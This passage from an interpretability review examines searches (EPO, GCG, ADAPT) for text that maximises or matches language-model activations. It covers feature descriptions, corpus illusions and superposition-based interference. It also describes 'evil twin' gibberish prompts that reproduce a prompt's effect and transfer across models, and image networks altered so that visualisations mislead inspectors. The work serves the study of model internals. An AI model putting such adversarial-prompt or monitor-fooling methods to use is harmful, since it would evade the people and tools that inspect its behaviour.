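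To match a whole vector, a text must match many coordinates at once. Suppose the coordinates are independent and Gaussian, and the target is close to the average in each, which is the easiest case. A random text then falls within a tenth of a standard deviation of the target about 8 per cent of the time in any one coordinate. Among the 2.4 × 10<sup>56</sup> texts of 12 tokens, we would expect about 28 to match in 50 coordinates, but only about 3 × 10<sup>−54</sup> to match in 100. A hidden state in Pythia-12B has 5,120 coordinates. These estimates are only illustrative, because real coordinates aren't independent.

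For a state steered at one layer, the three kinds of match compare as follows:

| Kind of match | Condition on the text $x$ | Does such a text exist? |
|---|---|---|
| Exact | $h(x) = h^*$ | Almost surely not, with unlimited precision |
| Approximate | $\lVert h(x) - h^* \rVert \le \varepsilon$ | Yes if $\varepsilon$ is at least $\lambda \lVert v \rVert$; otherwise unknown |
| Directional | $v \cdot h(x) \ge c$ | Yes, for any $c$ up to the highest value that text can reach |

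EPO's success on random directions therefore doesn't conflict with the non-surjectivity theorem. It also isn't evidence that the model uses those directions, because Thompson and colleagues chose them at random.

### What the nearest text can mean

For an unreachable target, the best a search can return is a nearest neighbour, and the choice of distance determines which text that is. Suppose the original prompt has the state (10, 0) and steering adds (0, 5), which makes the target (10, 5). Three texts are available:

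| Text | State | Distance to target | Cosine with target | Value along the steering direction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original prompt | (10, 0) | **5.0** | 0.89 | 0 |
| Text B | (16, 5) | 6.0 | **0.99** | 5 |
| Text C | (1, 9) | 9.8 | 0.54 | **9** |

Ordinary distance selects the original prompt, which has none of the added property, while the value along the steering direction selects text C, which has more of the property than the target but little else in common with it.

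Averages can also mislead because the nearest text may be about something that wasn't averaged. *Manifold Steering Reveals the Shared Geometry of Neural Network Representation and Behavior* (2026) studies questions such as which day comes four days after Monday. It finds that steering along a curve fitted to the model's states gives more natural outputs than steering in a straight line. Suppose the states for the seven days were evenly spaced on a ring of radius 10. The average of Monday and Thursday would be about 9.7 from each of them but only 8.1 from Tuesday and Wednesday, so the nearest text would be about Tuesday or Wednesday. The average of all seven days would be equally far from every day, so tiny irregularities in the ring would determine which was nearest.

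The nearest text can also miss information that the model can get from the target. Ramati, Gottesman and Geva (2025), in *Eliciting Textual Descriptions from Representations of Continuous Prompts*, studied soft prompts, whose vectors usually don't match any token's embedding. They cite earlier findings that soft prompts can work well even when their nearest tokens spell arbitrary or contradictory text. They copied the hidden states of a soft prompt into another run of the model, after several examples of task descriptions, and let the model continue. For a prompt trained to classify sentiment, the model once wrote "Identify the sentiment of a text: positive or negative". Some other descriptions were unclear, especially for prompts from early in training.

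## Does the text that most activates a feature show what the feature encodes?

A search for text that maximises a feature's activation often finds a recognisable pattern, sometimes one that a corpus scan missed. The pattern shows what activates the feature most strongly. But most of the feature's activity may be much weaker and come from quite different text, so even a real pattern may describe only a small part of what the feature responds to.

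### The "example" neuron

The most detailed case is the neuron in layer 10 of Pythia-12B on which Thompson and colleagues ran EPO 60 times. Almost every text that raised its activation above 5 contained some way of introducing an example. Many were ordinary phrases, such as "for example", "i.e.", "eg" and "so if", and the Spanish "ejemplo" worked too. Others were misspellings, including "exmaple", "Exsample" and a version of "example" broken across two lines. The search also produced combinations that hardly anyone would write, such as "ie for example" and "so for eged example".

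Six of the published texts give an idea of the range:

| Text | Kind | Cross-entropy | Activation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use this to program to a specific frequency, so for example | Ordinary phrase | 3.48 | 7.34 |
| company-phone-number,email-address Exsample | Misspelling | 3.89 | 5.04 |
| Select Correspond with Source (For exampl, | Misspelling | 6.85 | 8.06 |
| priced in relation to the previous price (ie example, if | Stacked | 3.81 | 6.71 |
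| arrows kindly headed link to a topic, for EX'd example | Stacked | 7.25 | 8.85 |
| Longlowball in percent apart used number (so for example | Ordinary phrase | 7.68 | 10.13 |

A corpus scan would have found the ordinary phrases. It would probably also have encountered "exmaple", a common typing error, but Thompson and colleagues kept only the top 64 passages from their scan of 500 million tokens, and passages with the correctly spelled phrase could easily fill that list. The stacked forms are so unusual that a scan might not find them at all.

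Thompson and colleagues infer from the stacked forms that the neuron responds to several phrases and becomes more active when more than one is present. The published figures only partly support this. Of two texts with similar cross-entropy, the stacked "(ie example, if" reached an activation of 6.71, while the plain "so for example" reached 7.34. The two highest activations, 10.16 and 10.13, came from unstacked texts ending in "example," and "so for example". A cleaner test would keep the earlier words fixed and change only the final phrase.

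Those earlier words clearly affect the activation, since "So for example" gave 7.34 after a readable instruction and 10.13 after near-nonsense about percentages. Seven of the 14 published texts open a bracket just before the phrase, and three mention percentages. Thompson and colleagues don't discuss this pattern, and it could be chance, but the neuron may respond most strongly to worked examples inside instructions or specifications. The label "example neuron" fits the texts whether or not that is true.

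To find which tokens matter, the same paper tries 32 replacements at each position, shortlisted by the gradient, and records the largest and smallest drops in activation. Suppose the original text scores 8. If the replacements at one position give scores between 1 and 7.5, the position matters but several tokens would work there. If they give scores between 0.5 and 2, only the original token works. For a neuron in layer 2, the tokens that mattered were near the end of the text, while a neuron in layer 17 depended much more on earlier tokens.

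### Descriptions that search corrected

Neuronpedia, a public website that catalogues SAE latents, gives each one a machine-written description and a list of the dataset examples that activate it most. Graham and colleagues show that this information was misleading for two latents.

The top dataset examples for one latent suggested that it responds to recent celebrities, but EPO and its variants reached higher activations with famous people from the past. Web text presumably mentions living celebrities far more often than historical figures, so it would be hard to tell from a scan of that text whether the latent responds to fame or recency. Cardoso and colleagues say a general advantage of search is that it can vary one property without the other, even when the two usually occur together in a corpus.

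For the other latent, the description itself was wrong. The latent responds mostly to the digit "1". GPT-4o's texts, which followed the description, activated it only weakly, while EPO's texts activated it strongly.

These are two selected cases, and Graham and colleagues don't count how often search corrected a description across their benchmark. Maximisation also tests only part of a description. Strong activations for historical figures show that "recent celebrities" is too narrow, but one would have to test the names of unknown people to learn whether the latent responds just as strongly to them.

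### Can people recognise the feature in the text?

Cardoso and colleagues asked three raters, one of them an author of the paper, to judge texts for 60 latents. For each latent, the raters saw one text from plain GCG, one from GCG with a fluency penalty and one from ADAPT, in random order. They scored each text from 1 to 5:

| Score | Meaning |
|---|---|
| 1 | No discernible pattern |
| 2 | Roughly the right subject, but otherwise uninterpretable |
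| 3 | Understandable with the context provided, but not from the text alone |
| 4 | The pattern is clear but differs from the dataset examples, for instance in language |
| 5 | The pattern is obvious and matches the dataset examples |

Agreement between the raters, measured by Krippendorff's α, was 0.650, where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is what chance would give.

For plain GCG, texts that activated the latent more strongly tended to score higher (correlation 0.645). Activation was measured by the text's rank among the latent's top 15 dataset examples, so a text ranked first activates the latent more strongly than any of them. These first-ranked texts were overwhelmingly interpretable, even though plain GCG does not favour readable text. The relationship was less clear at lower activations. The fluency penalty brought no significant improvement and only slightly narrowed the spread of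 scores.

A correlation of 0.645 means that activation accounts for about 42 per cent of the variation in scores. The choice of latents may have raised the correlation. Fifty of the 60 came from a sample weighted towards latents that were hard for GCG, and the authors added the other ten because their activation ratios were above 1. Mixing hard cases with chosen successes widens the range of activations, which tends to strengthen a correlation.

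ADAPT's texts had the highest average score, and the paper reports a *p*-value below 10<sup>−8</sup> for the difference. The evidence is probably weaker than this suggests, because the test seems to have treated three raters' scores for the same text as independent observations, which they aren't. A Wilcoxon signed-rank test on 60 pairs can give a statistic of at most 1,830, but the paper reports 4,459.5.

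A more basic limitation is that the raters had already been told what the latent encodes. Before scoring, they read an explanation of it, which the authors had written because some patterns are hard to infer, and saw the top dataset examples with the activating tokens highlighted. They also saw the model's top three predictions for the next word after each text, which help with latents that are about the next word. The test therefore measured whether people can recognise a known feature in a text. A researcher with an unexplained latent has to discover the feature, which is harder, and a score of 3 means the text wouldn't have been enough to do that.

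The top score also requires a match with the dataset examples, so a text that shows something new can't get it. A text about a nineteenth-century actress might get only a 4 for the famous-people latent, although it would be more informative than a text that matched the examples.

### A test of prediction, from image research

In *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*, Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) ran a test closer to discovery, using Inception V1, a network that classifies photographs. For one unit at a time, they showed people reference images. Some were synthetic, made by activation maximisation, and others were natural photographs that strongly activated the unit. They then showed two new photographs and asked which would strongly activate the unit. Guessing would be right half the time.

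In the first experiment, ten participants chose correctly 82 per cent of the time with synthetic references and 92 per cent with natural ones. They were also more confident with natural references, and about 3.7 seconds faster. With no references, they did little better than chance. The synthetic images therefore carried information about the units, but less than a few well-chosen photographs did.

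A second experiment, with 23 participants, varied the number of reference images. When shown one strongly activating image, participants answered about 65 per cent of questions correctly if it was synthetic and 73 per cent if it was natural. With nine strongly activating images and nine weakly activating ones, they answered 72 and 91 per cent correctly, so the additional images helped much more when they were natural. People with experience of such networks did no better than people without it. Participants also did not do significantly better on units that earlier researchers had singled out as easy to interpret.

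The test images were natural too, which could give natural references an unfair advantage. Borowski and colleagues answer that an explanation is meant to show how a unit behaves on natural input. They found no evidence in this experiment that synthetic images capture a unit's preferences more precisely, as supporters had argued they would because they aren't restricted to natural images.

Borowski and colleagues' result applies equally well to text if the question is how a latent behaves on ordinary prose, and top dataset examples are then the baseline other methods have to beat. But Thompson and colleagues are also interested in inputs unlike the training data, such as those an adversary might use, and natural examples can't show much about those. Another difference from the image case is that text from EPO can stay close to ordinary prose, whereas synthetic images often look unlike any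 photograph.

The same kind of test would be easy to run on text. A reader would see several texts found by a search, without an explanation of the latent, and then choose which of two new passages activates it more. *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (2021) describes a stricter version, in which people see two copies of an image, each with a different region covered, and decide which covering changes the unit's activation less. With text, a reader could decide which of two words can be deleted without affecting the latent. Someone who correctly understood the "example" neuron should be able to answer such questions, including whether the opening bracket matters.

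Natural references had another advantage in the photograph study because they came from the same collection as the test images, the ImageNet validation set. An explanation based on one collection can do well on that collection and fail on another, and there is strong evidence that this happens with text.

### One neuron, a different pattern in each corpus

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues (2021), in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT*, recorded how strongly neurons in BERT's final layer responded to 624,712 sentences from four corpora. The Quora questions that most activated neuron 221 were about the meaning of songs. In Wikipedia passages from a question-answering dataset, the top sentences began with dates and described historical events. In novels, they described someone taking out a document or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who looked at only one corpus would have reached a clear but misleading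 explanation of the neuron.

Two annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences without knowing how the sets had been chosen. Both found a pattern in 20 of 25 sets of the sentences that most strongly activated a neuron, compared with 4 of 29 sets of random sentences. But both also found one in 27 of 33 sets chosen using a random direction instead of a neuron. Across four corpora, the average neuron had 2.5 distinct patterns.

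Bolukbasi and colleagues attribute the illusion mainly to the geometry of BERT's activation space. The four corpora occupy separate regions of that space, and sentences about similar things lie close together within each region. The top ten sentences in any direction tend to come from one edge of a region, so they share a subject whether or not the direction encodes it. A question about a song and a sentence about a battle can have the same activation for neuron 221 and still differ in the other 767 dimensions. Annotators also sometimes saw patterns that weren't there. The most generous annotator found nearly three times as many patterns per direction as the strictest.

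All of this concerns sentences from a corpus, not text found by search. Thompson and colleagues cite the paper as a reason to search, because any given corpus may lack the text that most activates a feature, and also as a reason for caution, because the most activating text may not be typical of the feature.

A search can produce a similar illusion on its own. Texts from one EPO run descend from a few ancestors, so they share words for reasons unrelated to the feature. In the layer-27 neuron's frontier, five texts share the words "I think Jace is the", which aren't needed to activate it. A reader shown only those five might conclude that the neuron responds to opinions about people. People also found patterns in the top sentences for random directions, which nobody has reason to think the model uses, so finding a pattern isn't evidence that a direction is a feature. The ratings in the ADAPT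 study did not include random directions as a control.

The recommended remedy is to use several corpora. *Interpreting Context Look-ups in Transformers* (2024) did this when studying neurons that promote a particular next word. Each neuron's strongest prompts came from at least two parts of the Pile, which makes a consistent pattern among them more meaningful. The paper acknowledges that the illusion could still arise if a neuron activated most strongly in only one kind of text.

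The equivalent for a search is to run it from many unrelated starting texts. Thompson and colleagues note that EPO already produces some variety, because runs from different random starts get stuck at different local maxima. This makes it worse at finding the highest activation but better at showing what a feature responds to. If one run in 20 would reveal a second pattern, five runs would miss it 77 per cent of the time, and 60 runs would miss it less than 5 per cent of the time. Several runs can still end in the same pattern, so researchers who optimise images have added a reward for results that differ from one another. Thompson and colleagues would like a text version that looks for prompts that activate the same feature through different parts of the network.

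### Below the peak

Even 60 runs mainly show text that produces high activation, because the search selects for it. The "example" neuron is polysemantic, meaning it responds to several unrelated things. Thompson and colleagues report that many unrelated prompts activate it up to about 5, and that example phrases dominate only above that level.

How much this matters depends on how often the neuron exceeds 5, which they don't report. Suppose it does so on one token in 100,000 and lies between 1 and 5 on one token in 100. The explanation "introduces an example" would cover only about a thousandth of the tokens on which the neuron exceeds 1. The other 99.9 per cent could affect the model's behaviour much more in total, because later layers use the neuron's output at every level. The explanation could still be useful more narrowly, because an activation above 5 might be a reliable sign that the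 text is introducing an example, even though lower activations provide almost no evidence of this.

For some neurons, even the texts that activate them most can't be explained. Thompson and colleagues used EPO to find texts that activated neuron 1000 in layer 3 more strongly than anything in their corpus, where the highest activation was 4.6. The strongest texts included words for components, such as "modules" and "subsystem", numbered list items such as "1:" and "2:", and the word "depending". The researchers found no common idea behind these and describe the neuron's behaviour as hard to decipher. The varied results were still useful because they discouraged a simple explanation.

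SAE latents are supposed to reduce this problem, which may partly explain why ADAPT's raters could interpret so many of the strongest texts. But the raters judged only optimised texts and top dataset examples, so their ratings don't show whether the explanations also fit texts that activate the same latents weakly.

The usual reply is to look at several levels of activation. Researchers who work with corpora often include passages from lower percentiles alongside the top ones. A search can also aim for a chosen activation $c$ instead of the maximum, by solving

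$$\min_x \, (f(x) - c)^2 .$$

With $c = 3$, repeated runs on the "example" neuron should return some of the unrelated prompts that maximizing the activation misses. The runs wouldn't show which of those prompts are common, because a search returns texts that are easy for it to reach, and these may be rare in ordinary writing. A random sample of passages with activations near 3 would show this better. The texts on an EPO frontier can't replace that sample either, because they share so many words, even though they cover a range of activations.

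Bolukbasi and colleagues sorted each corpus into five bands by a neuron's activation and checked whether a word became steadily more or less common from the lowest band to the highest. For neuron 275, "quick" became steadily rarer among the Quora questions. Chance alone would give a steady rise or fall for 1.7 per cent of neuron–word pairs. The observed figure was 23 to 30 per cent, depending on the corpus, which means that many neurons carry information about words throughout their range. However, only about 1.6 per cent of pairs changed in the same direction in all four corpora, though this is still far more than chance would give across all four. This suggests that some relationships are general but most hold only within one kind of text.

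### Above the range of ordinary text

A search can also push a feature far beyond any value it takes on ordinary text. In *Don't trust your eyes*, Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023) show that such a search can be badly misleading in image networks. They altered networks so that activation maximisation produced false pictures while the networks still classified photographs almost exactly as before.

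One alteration uses a small circuit. Suppose one unit detects feathers and another detects doughnuts. The circuit adds a classifier that can distinguish natural photographs from pictures made by optimisation with 99.49 per cent accuracy. The circuit then passes on the feather unit's activation for photographs and the doughnut unit's for optimised pictures. Maximising the circuit's output therefore produces pictures of doughnuts, although on photographs the circuit responds only to feathers. Replacing every unit in the last layer of Inception V1 with such a circuit lowered the network's accuracy only from 69.1 to 68.7 per cent.

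The other alteration doesn't require a classifier. Suppose no photograph ever activates a unit above 10. We can add a term to the unit's activation that stays at zero until the activation passes 10, then grows in response to some unrelated pattern. The unit still responds to photographs as before, but a search for the input that most activates it soon passes 10 and then moves toward the unrelated pattern. Geirhos and colleagues used this idea to make all 512 units in one layer of another network, ResNet-50, produce nearly identical pictures without changing the network's accuracy.

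Few people would have a reason to sabotage a network like this, so Geirhos and colleagues also checked unmodified networks. If an optimised picture of a cat shows what makes a unit respond to cats, it should activate much the same units in earlier layers as photographs of cats do. They found that the networks mostly processed optimised pictures along different paths from photographs. They also proved that nobody can guarantee such pictures are reliable without already knowing a lot about the network. They still consider the pictures useful and hope for networks designed to make the pictures more reliable.

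Text searches also produce activations beyond the ordinary range. In the ContextBench tests, EPO's texts within the fluency limits had an average activation ratio of 3.11, and the highest ratio was 27. Some of these ratios are probably too high, because Graham and colleagues also report ratios of up to 35 for the dataset examples, where the ratio should never exceed 1. But even a moderate ratio above 1 means that no passage in the scanned corpus shows how the feature behaves at that activation level.

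ADAPT's human ratings are the best evidence that this isn't usually a serious problem for text. If activations above the corpus maximum came mostly from patterns unrelated to the feature, raters should have found those texts hard to recognise, but they found them the easiest. The ratings cover only one small model, and the raters could see the explanation. One could check further by recording which other latents are active on the optimised text and on the top dataset examples. If few latents are active on both, the optimised text is probably activating the target latent in an unusual way, even if it looks reasonable to a reader. One could also cap the search at the corpus maximum, but this would miss some of the unusual triggers that make search attractive.

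### When the search takes a shortcut

Readable text can also meet the objective in a way that nobody intended. In one story from Graham and colleagues' sentence-rewriting task, economic experts find a young politician's healthcare plan "sound". The goal was to make "rash", in the sense of hasty, more likely. EPO's new sentence was "Quality had pictures with shingles indeed is predominance plus fever headache." Shingles causes a skin rash, so the sentence made the word likely in its medical sense. In another story, adding "however" to a sentence about new locks and an alarm changed the expected word from "secure" to "vulnerable".

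Graham and colleagues checked 20 stories by hand to see how common such shortcuts were. EPO and GCG each put the target word into the sentence in eight of the 20. EPO-Assist did so in two, perhaps because GPT-4o's rewriting kept the sentence closer to the story. Changes of word sense and added conjunctions were rare. Rejecting any candidate that contains the target word prevents the most common shortcut. Thompson and colleagues do this when they search for prompts that make a given word the most likely next word.

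These stories target the next word, and a search for text that activates a latent may take shortcuts more or less often, but the danger is similar. A latent that seems to encode sarcasm might respond mainly to the phrase "yeah, right", and a search would quickly settle on it.

Graham and colleagues reply that a shortcut of this kind can be informative. If a latent responds strongly to particular words and hardly at all to the concept behind them, the search has found a fact about the latent. For their own digit "1" latent, the simple lexical answer was right and the published description was wrong. "Shingles" is also informative, since it shows that the model's probability for "rash" combines two senses of the word, but it reveals little about when the model expects experts to call a plan hasty.

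They inspect the texts by hand to separate informative shortcuts from meaningless artefacts. Controlled examples would make that judgement less subjective. For the sarcasm latent, one would write passages with and without sarcasm and with and without the phrase, and the activations might look like this:

| | Contains "yeah, right" | Doesn't contain it |
|---|---|---|
| Sarcastic | 9 | 1 |
| Sincere | 8 | 0 |

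These invented numbers would mean that the latent tracks the phrase and sarcasm adds very little. If instead the sarcastic passage without the phrase scored 8 and the sincere one with it scored 1, the original description would hold. A search for the maximum would probably return a sarcastic passage containing "yeah, right" in both cases, so its result alone wouldn't show which description is right.

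## What does unreadable text that matches an activation tell us?

Searches that don't penalise strange text usually produce gibberish, and the gibberish often works. In *Prompts have evil twins*, Melamed, McCabe and colleagues (2023) looked for a string that would make the chat model Vicuna respond as it does to "Name two ways to aerate soil." The search returned "Argaacter aerate soil kar két waysierno". This string still contains "aerate soil" and "ways", and "két" is Hungarian for "two".

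The example suggests that such text works through shared content. The model extracts the same content as it would from an ordinary sentence, and the noise has little effect. The rival explanation is interference, in which the tokens are unrelated to the target but each pushes the activation slightly in the target's direction, and the pushes add up. Researchers can learn something about what the target represents from text that works through shared content, but text that works through interference shows only which unrelated things the target's direction overlaps with.

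### How unrelated features can add up

Because a model's features outnumber the dimensions of its hidden states, some of their directions overlap, an arrangement called superposition. Stevinson, Prieto and colleagues (2025), in *Adversarial Vulnerability from Interference Between Features in Superposition*, give a formula for the effect. If a hidden state is a sum of feature directions $v_i$ of length 1 with strengths $a_i$, then its inner product with $v_j$ is

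$$v_j \cdot h = a_j + \sum_{i \neq j} a_i \,(v_j \cdot v_i).$$

The sum on the right is the interference. It can be large even when feature $j$ is absent and $a_j$ is zero.

Suppose a model represents legal advice by the direction (1, 0, 0), recipes by (0.6, 0.8, 0) and football by (0.6, 0, 0.8). One text gives legal advice at strength 1.2. Another mixes recipes and football, each at strength 1, and has no legal content. The last three columns show the inner product of each state with the three directions:

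| Text | Hidden state | Legal advice | Recipes | Football |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Legal advice | (1.2, 0, 0) | 1.2 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Recipes and football | (1.2, 0.8, 0.8) | 1.2 | 1.36 | 1.36 |

The two texts score the same in a search that maximises the legal-advice feature, but the rest of the model can process them differently because the second state also has large components in other directions.

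Real overlaps are usually much smaller than 0.6. *Adversarial Examples Are Not Bugs, They Are Superposition* (2025) explains that models can learn negative biases that suppress interference below a threshold. This works on ordinary inputs, where the total interference stays limited, but a search can choose a combination of features that exceeds the threshold. For example, 40 features might be active at strength 1, each with an overlap of 0.1 or −0.1 with the target. If the signs are random, the total is typically about 0.6, and a bias of −1 removes it. If a search finds 40 features that all overlap positively, the total is 4 and the bias leaves 3.

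Matching a whole vector this way is much harder, because the parts perpendicular to the target must also cancel. If those 40 features are otherwise at right angles to one another, they add 4 along the target direction and about 6.3 perpendicular to it, so the state is 58 degrees from the target. In the three-dimensional example, the perpendicular parts would cancel if football had the direction (0.6, −0.8, 0), because the mixed text would then have the state (1.2, 0, 0), exactly like the legal text. Interference is therefore a more plausible explanation for text that maximises one feature than for text that closely matches a complete hidden state.

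Stevinson and colleagues tested the mechanism on small networks that squeeze many classes through a narrow layer. They calculated which change to the input would best exploit the overlaps between classes, then ran a standard gradient attack. The attack's changes had a cosine similarity with the calculated ones of 0.97 for six classes in two dimensions and 0.92 for 90 classes in 30 dimensions. When the layer had as many dimensions as there were classes, the network represented the classes at right angles to one another, and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded. *Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) had already found that vulnerability to such attacks more than triples as superposition forms.

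The pattern also appears in image classifiers. One attack that made a network mistake a truck for a car also lowered its score for "horse" and raised its score for "ship". In a ten-class classifier, the overlaps between classes predicted these side effects with a correlation of 0.89 when the final layer had two dimensions, but only 0.16 when it had ten. These experiments show that superposition is enough to cause the vulnerability, but not that it is the usual cause. None of them involved a language model or the replacement of whole tokens.

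### Evidence for shared content

The evil-twins search uses GCG to imitate an ordinary prompt $p^*$ through 100 sampled responses $d_i$, as described earlier. The prompt $p$ that it looks for minimises an estimate of the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the two prompts' responses:

$$\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \big[\log P(d_i \mid p^*) - \log P(d_i \mid p)\big].$$

For comparison, Melamed and colleagues showed GPT-4 the same responses and asked it to guess the prompt. For the soil prompt, GPT-4 guessed "How can I aerate soil in my garden?", which had a divergence of 19.4 nats from the original, compared with only 3.7 for the gibberish. The divergence adds up over the whole response, so 19.4 nats over a response of 100 tokens would be about 0.19 nats per token.

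The comparison shows that a readable paraphrase can be a worse match than gibberish, but GPT-4's task was difficult. GPT-4's guess leaves out "two", which presumably changes how many suggestions Vicuna gives.

The starting text matters here too. Across 100 prompts, GCG did about as well as GPT-4 when it started from arbitrary tokens. When it started from GPT-4's guess, it improved on that guess 92 per cent of the time. So the best twins began as readable text and may have kept some of its words. But GPT-4's guess about soil contained neither "két" nor "ways", so the search must have added them. Because the search selected words only for making the responses more likely, the appearance of words with the right meaning is good evidence for shared content in this case.

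Melamed and colleagues also gave 100 of Vicuna's twins to other models and asked GPT-4 to rate how well the responses answered the original prompts. The larger models date from 2024 or earlier:

| Model | Share of responses with the top rating |
|---|---|
| Gemini Pro | 75% |
| Vicuna-7B, on which the search ran | 71% |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 63% |
| GPT-4 | 62% |
| Claude 3 Sonnet | 54% |
| Claude 3 Haiku | 36% |

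Twins can work on models other than the one used in the search even if they carry no real meaning, because attacks based on interference can transfer too. In the small networks that Stevinson and colleagues trained, attacks on one network worked on another only 5 per cent of the time when the input features were independent, but 98 per cent of the time when correlations in the data forced every network to arrange its features in nearly the same way. Language models learn from much the same text, so they may share many overlaps between features. Transfer therefore shows that a twin doesn't depend on a quirk of one model, but it can't distinguish shared content from interference.

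Another test replaced single tokens in the first six positions of each prompt with a placeholder for unknown text. The replacements generally changed the responses more in the twins than in the original prompts. If a twin consisted of a few meaningful words and some harmless noise, most replacements should have had little effect, so the odd-looking tokens seem to contribute something. This is what we would expect from interference, although some of these tokens may be foreign words or fragments with the right meaning, like "két".

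Duan, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Unnatural Languages Are Not Bugs but Features for LLMs*, built a search around shared content. For each sentence, they looked for a noisy string that two models, Mistral-7B and Vicuna-7B, would translate back into the original. They then asked models questions about the noisy strings. Some strings described invented things, so that models couldn't answer from memory, and others were simple arithmetic problems. The search started from the original words in shuffled order with exclamation marks added, and these starting strings served as a baseline. The table gives average accuracy for five models that took no part in the search:

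| Context | Invented facts | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|
| Original text | 98% | 88% |
| Shuffled words | 54% | 27% |
| Text found by search | 80% | 54% |

With the shuffled words alone, the models could already give more than half of the answers about invented facts, so much of the accuracy comes from keywords that were present before the search. The search then added about 26 percentage points on both tasks. That gain is hard to attribute to interference, because the models had to work out quantities and relations that the questions didn't mention. When Duan and colleagues started without the original words and barred the search from using them, the results were much worse. The finding therefore applies to scrambled text that keeps some of its original words, and it may not hold for gibberish that shares no words with any natural counterpart.

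Fine-tuning gave more mixed evidence. Duan and colleagues replaced the instructions in a set of 1,000 training examples with noisy versions and kept the readable answers. On one benchmark, Llama-3-70B scored 74.8 per cent after this training and 76.0 per cent after training on the readable instructions. But it still scored 63.1 per cent when the instructions were empty, so it learned much of what it needed from the answers. In a more informative second experiment, base and chat models trained on noisy arithmetic problems solved 31.8 per cent of new noisy ones, compared with 20.6 per cent after training on readable problems. The noise seems to contain regularities that a model can learn.

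Both searches matched outputs, and neither tried to reproduce a hidden state, so a twin could produce the right answer by an unusual route.

### What happens inside the model

Melamed and colleagues looked for such a route in their 2025 study of optimised prompts, which covers 17 open models of up to 3 billion parameters and a small model trained on children's stories. The story model is useful because its tokens are whole words. For "Bob proudly showed them the picture he had just printed", the search found a string of about 20 tokens that includes "display", "page", "beamed" and "show", which are all related to the original sentence but don't appear in it.

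The related words mattered little individually. Deleting the final exclamation mark changed the responses by 14.04 nats, deleting "Timothy" changed them by 2.55, and no other deletion had an effect above 0.70. The exclamation mark probably had the largest effect because, without final punctuation, the model tends to continue the sentence instead of starting a new one. The original text showed a similar pattern, with a change of 17.82 nats for deleting the full stop and 1.07 for deleting "Bob". Several related words could still matter together, because deleting "display" leaves "show" in place.

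Across the models, one token usually had far more influence than the rest. In base models it was most often punctuation, and the other influential tokens were mostly nouns. Natural prompts showed the same pattern. In *Evil twins are not that evil*, Rakotonirina, Kervadec and colleagues (2024) also found that the last token of an optimised prompt is often intelligible and strongly affects the response, and that experts can pick out the influential tokens afterwards.

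The experiments measured different things, which may explain why these results seem to conflict with the earlier finding that almost every token matters. The earlier experiment compared twins with natural prompts and looked only at the first six positions, while the later ones compared tokens within a prompt, including the last. Replacing a token with a placeholder may also disturb the model in ways that deleting it doesn't.

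Optimised prompts also contain more tokens that are rare in the training data. Melamed and colleagues suggest that the model has learned less about these tokens, so they may give the search a stronger signal. But most tokens in any vocabulary are rare, so a search that tries tokens from all over the vocabulary will leave many rare ones in positions that hardly matter. Their presence is therefore weak evidence that they have any effect.

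Melamed and colleagues compared the hidden states by training simple classifiers on a few coordinates of the last token's state. The classifiers separated optimised from natural prompts with high accuracy at many layers, but did little better than chance at separating natural prompts from random ones. This is surprising and makes it hard to know what they detect. They may partly be detecting the last token, since the published optimised prompts from Pythia end in unusual punctuation, such as "?)." where the original prompt ends in a plain full stop. Pairs of prompts with the same last token would be a better test.

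To test whether the difference affects the response, the 2025 study set the most distinctive coordinates to zero and counted how many of the ten most likely next tokens stayed the same. If optimised prompts depended on a special mechanism in those coordinates, zeroing them should have changed the likely tokens more for optimised prompts than for natural ones. In most layers it changed them about equally for both, though more than zeroing random coordinates did. George Washington University's *Intriguing properties of language models*, which summarises the group's work, concludes that the evidence doesn't support a dedicated "optimized-prompt subspace". The test would miss a mechanism that uses directions spread over many coordinates.

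The last experiment in the study converted each layer's state into next-token probabilities. In instruction-tuned models, the original prompts and their twins gave similar probabilities in the early layers, different ones in the middle and similar ones again at the end. In base models they differed from early on. The similarity at the end is by design, because the search rewarded matching responses and the researchers discarded pairs that differed by more than 10 nats. The main finding is the difference in the middle layers, which suggests that a twin can give the right answer without resembling the original in the layers where researchers most often look for features.

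Duan and colleagues report that noisy and natural contexts become more similar inside the model once it reads a question about them, and they infer that the question helps the model reorganise the words. However, in a left-to-right model, the context's states can't change after the question arrives, so their measure must include states from the question. The question has the same words in both prompts, which would make the measured states more alike even without any reorganising. Repeating the measurement with an unrelated context would show how much of the effect comes from the shared question.

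### Metamers: matching the activation itself

The clearest experiment with matched activations comes from research on vision and hearing. In *Model metamers reveal divergent invariances between biological and artificial neural networks*, Feather, Leclerc and colleagues (2023) started from noise and adjusted it until it produced nearly the same activations as a natural image or sound at a chosen stage of a network. They call the result a model metamer, after the term for physically different stimuli that people can't tell apart. They accepted a metamer only if the network put it in the same class as the original and its activations were far closer to the original's than the activations of random pairs were to each other.

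People then sorted the images into 16 categories. They could recognise metamers from early stages, but many from the latest stages look like noise, and on these people were close to chance for all ten standard vision networks. The networks still classified these metamers correctly. Results were similar for metamers of spoken words from two hearing networks and for metamers from networks trained without labels. Poor optimisation doesn't explain the results, because the activations matched closely and the remaining differences didn't predict which metamers people could recognise.

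Some of the attempted remedies have parallels in text. Rewarding smooth images, which is similar to penalising improbable text, made the metamers easier to recognise. Training the network to resist adversarial attacks helped more, but people still couldn't recognise many metamers from late stages. Other networks also tended to misclassify the metamers that people found hard to recognise, so part of what each network ignores is specific to that network. *Understanding Cross-Model Perceptual Invariances Through Ensemble Metamers* (2025) supports this by showing that switching between several networks during the search can produce recognisable images, even from late layers. Using several models may work less well for text, since Duan and colleagues searched with two language models at once and still got gibberish.

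A metamer's match to a photograph at one stage of the network also affects the later stages. They receive almost the same activations from the noise as they would from the photograph, so they respond in almost the same way.

### A match at one place and a match that lasts

In a language model, a close match at one place may disappear a layer later, because each Transformer layer can copy information from earlier positions into later ones. If two texts have the same state at the last position but different states before it, the next layer can make the last states differ. Feather and colleagues avoided this problem by using only stages where all of a network's branches come together.

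| What the text matches | What can still differ | Will later layers respond in the same way? |
|---|---|---|
| One feature at one position | Every other direction in that state, and all other positions | Only if they depend mainly on that feature |
| The whole state at one position | The states at earlier positions | Not necessarily |
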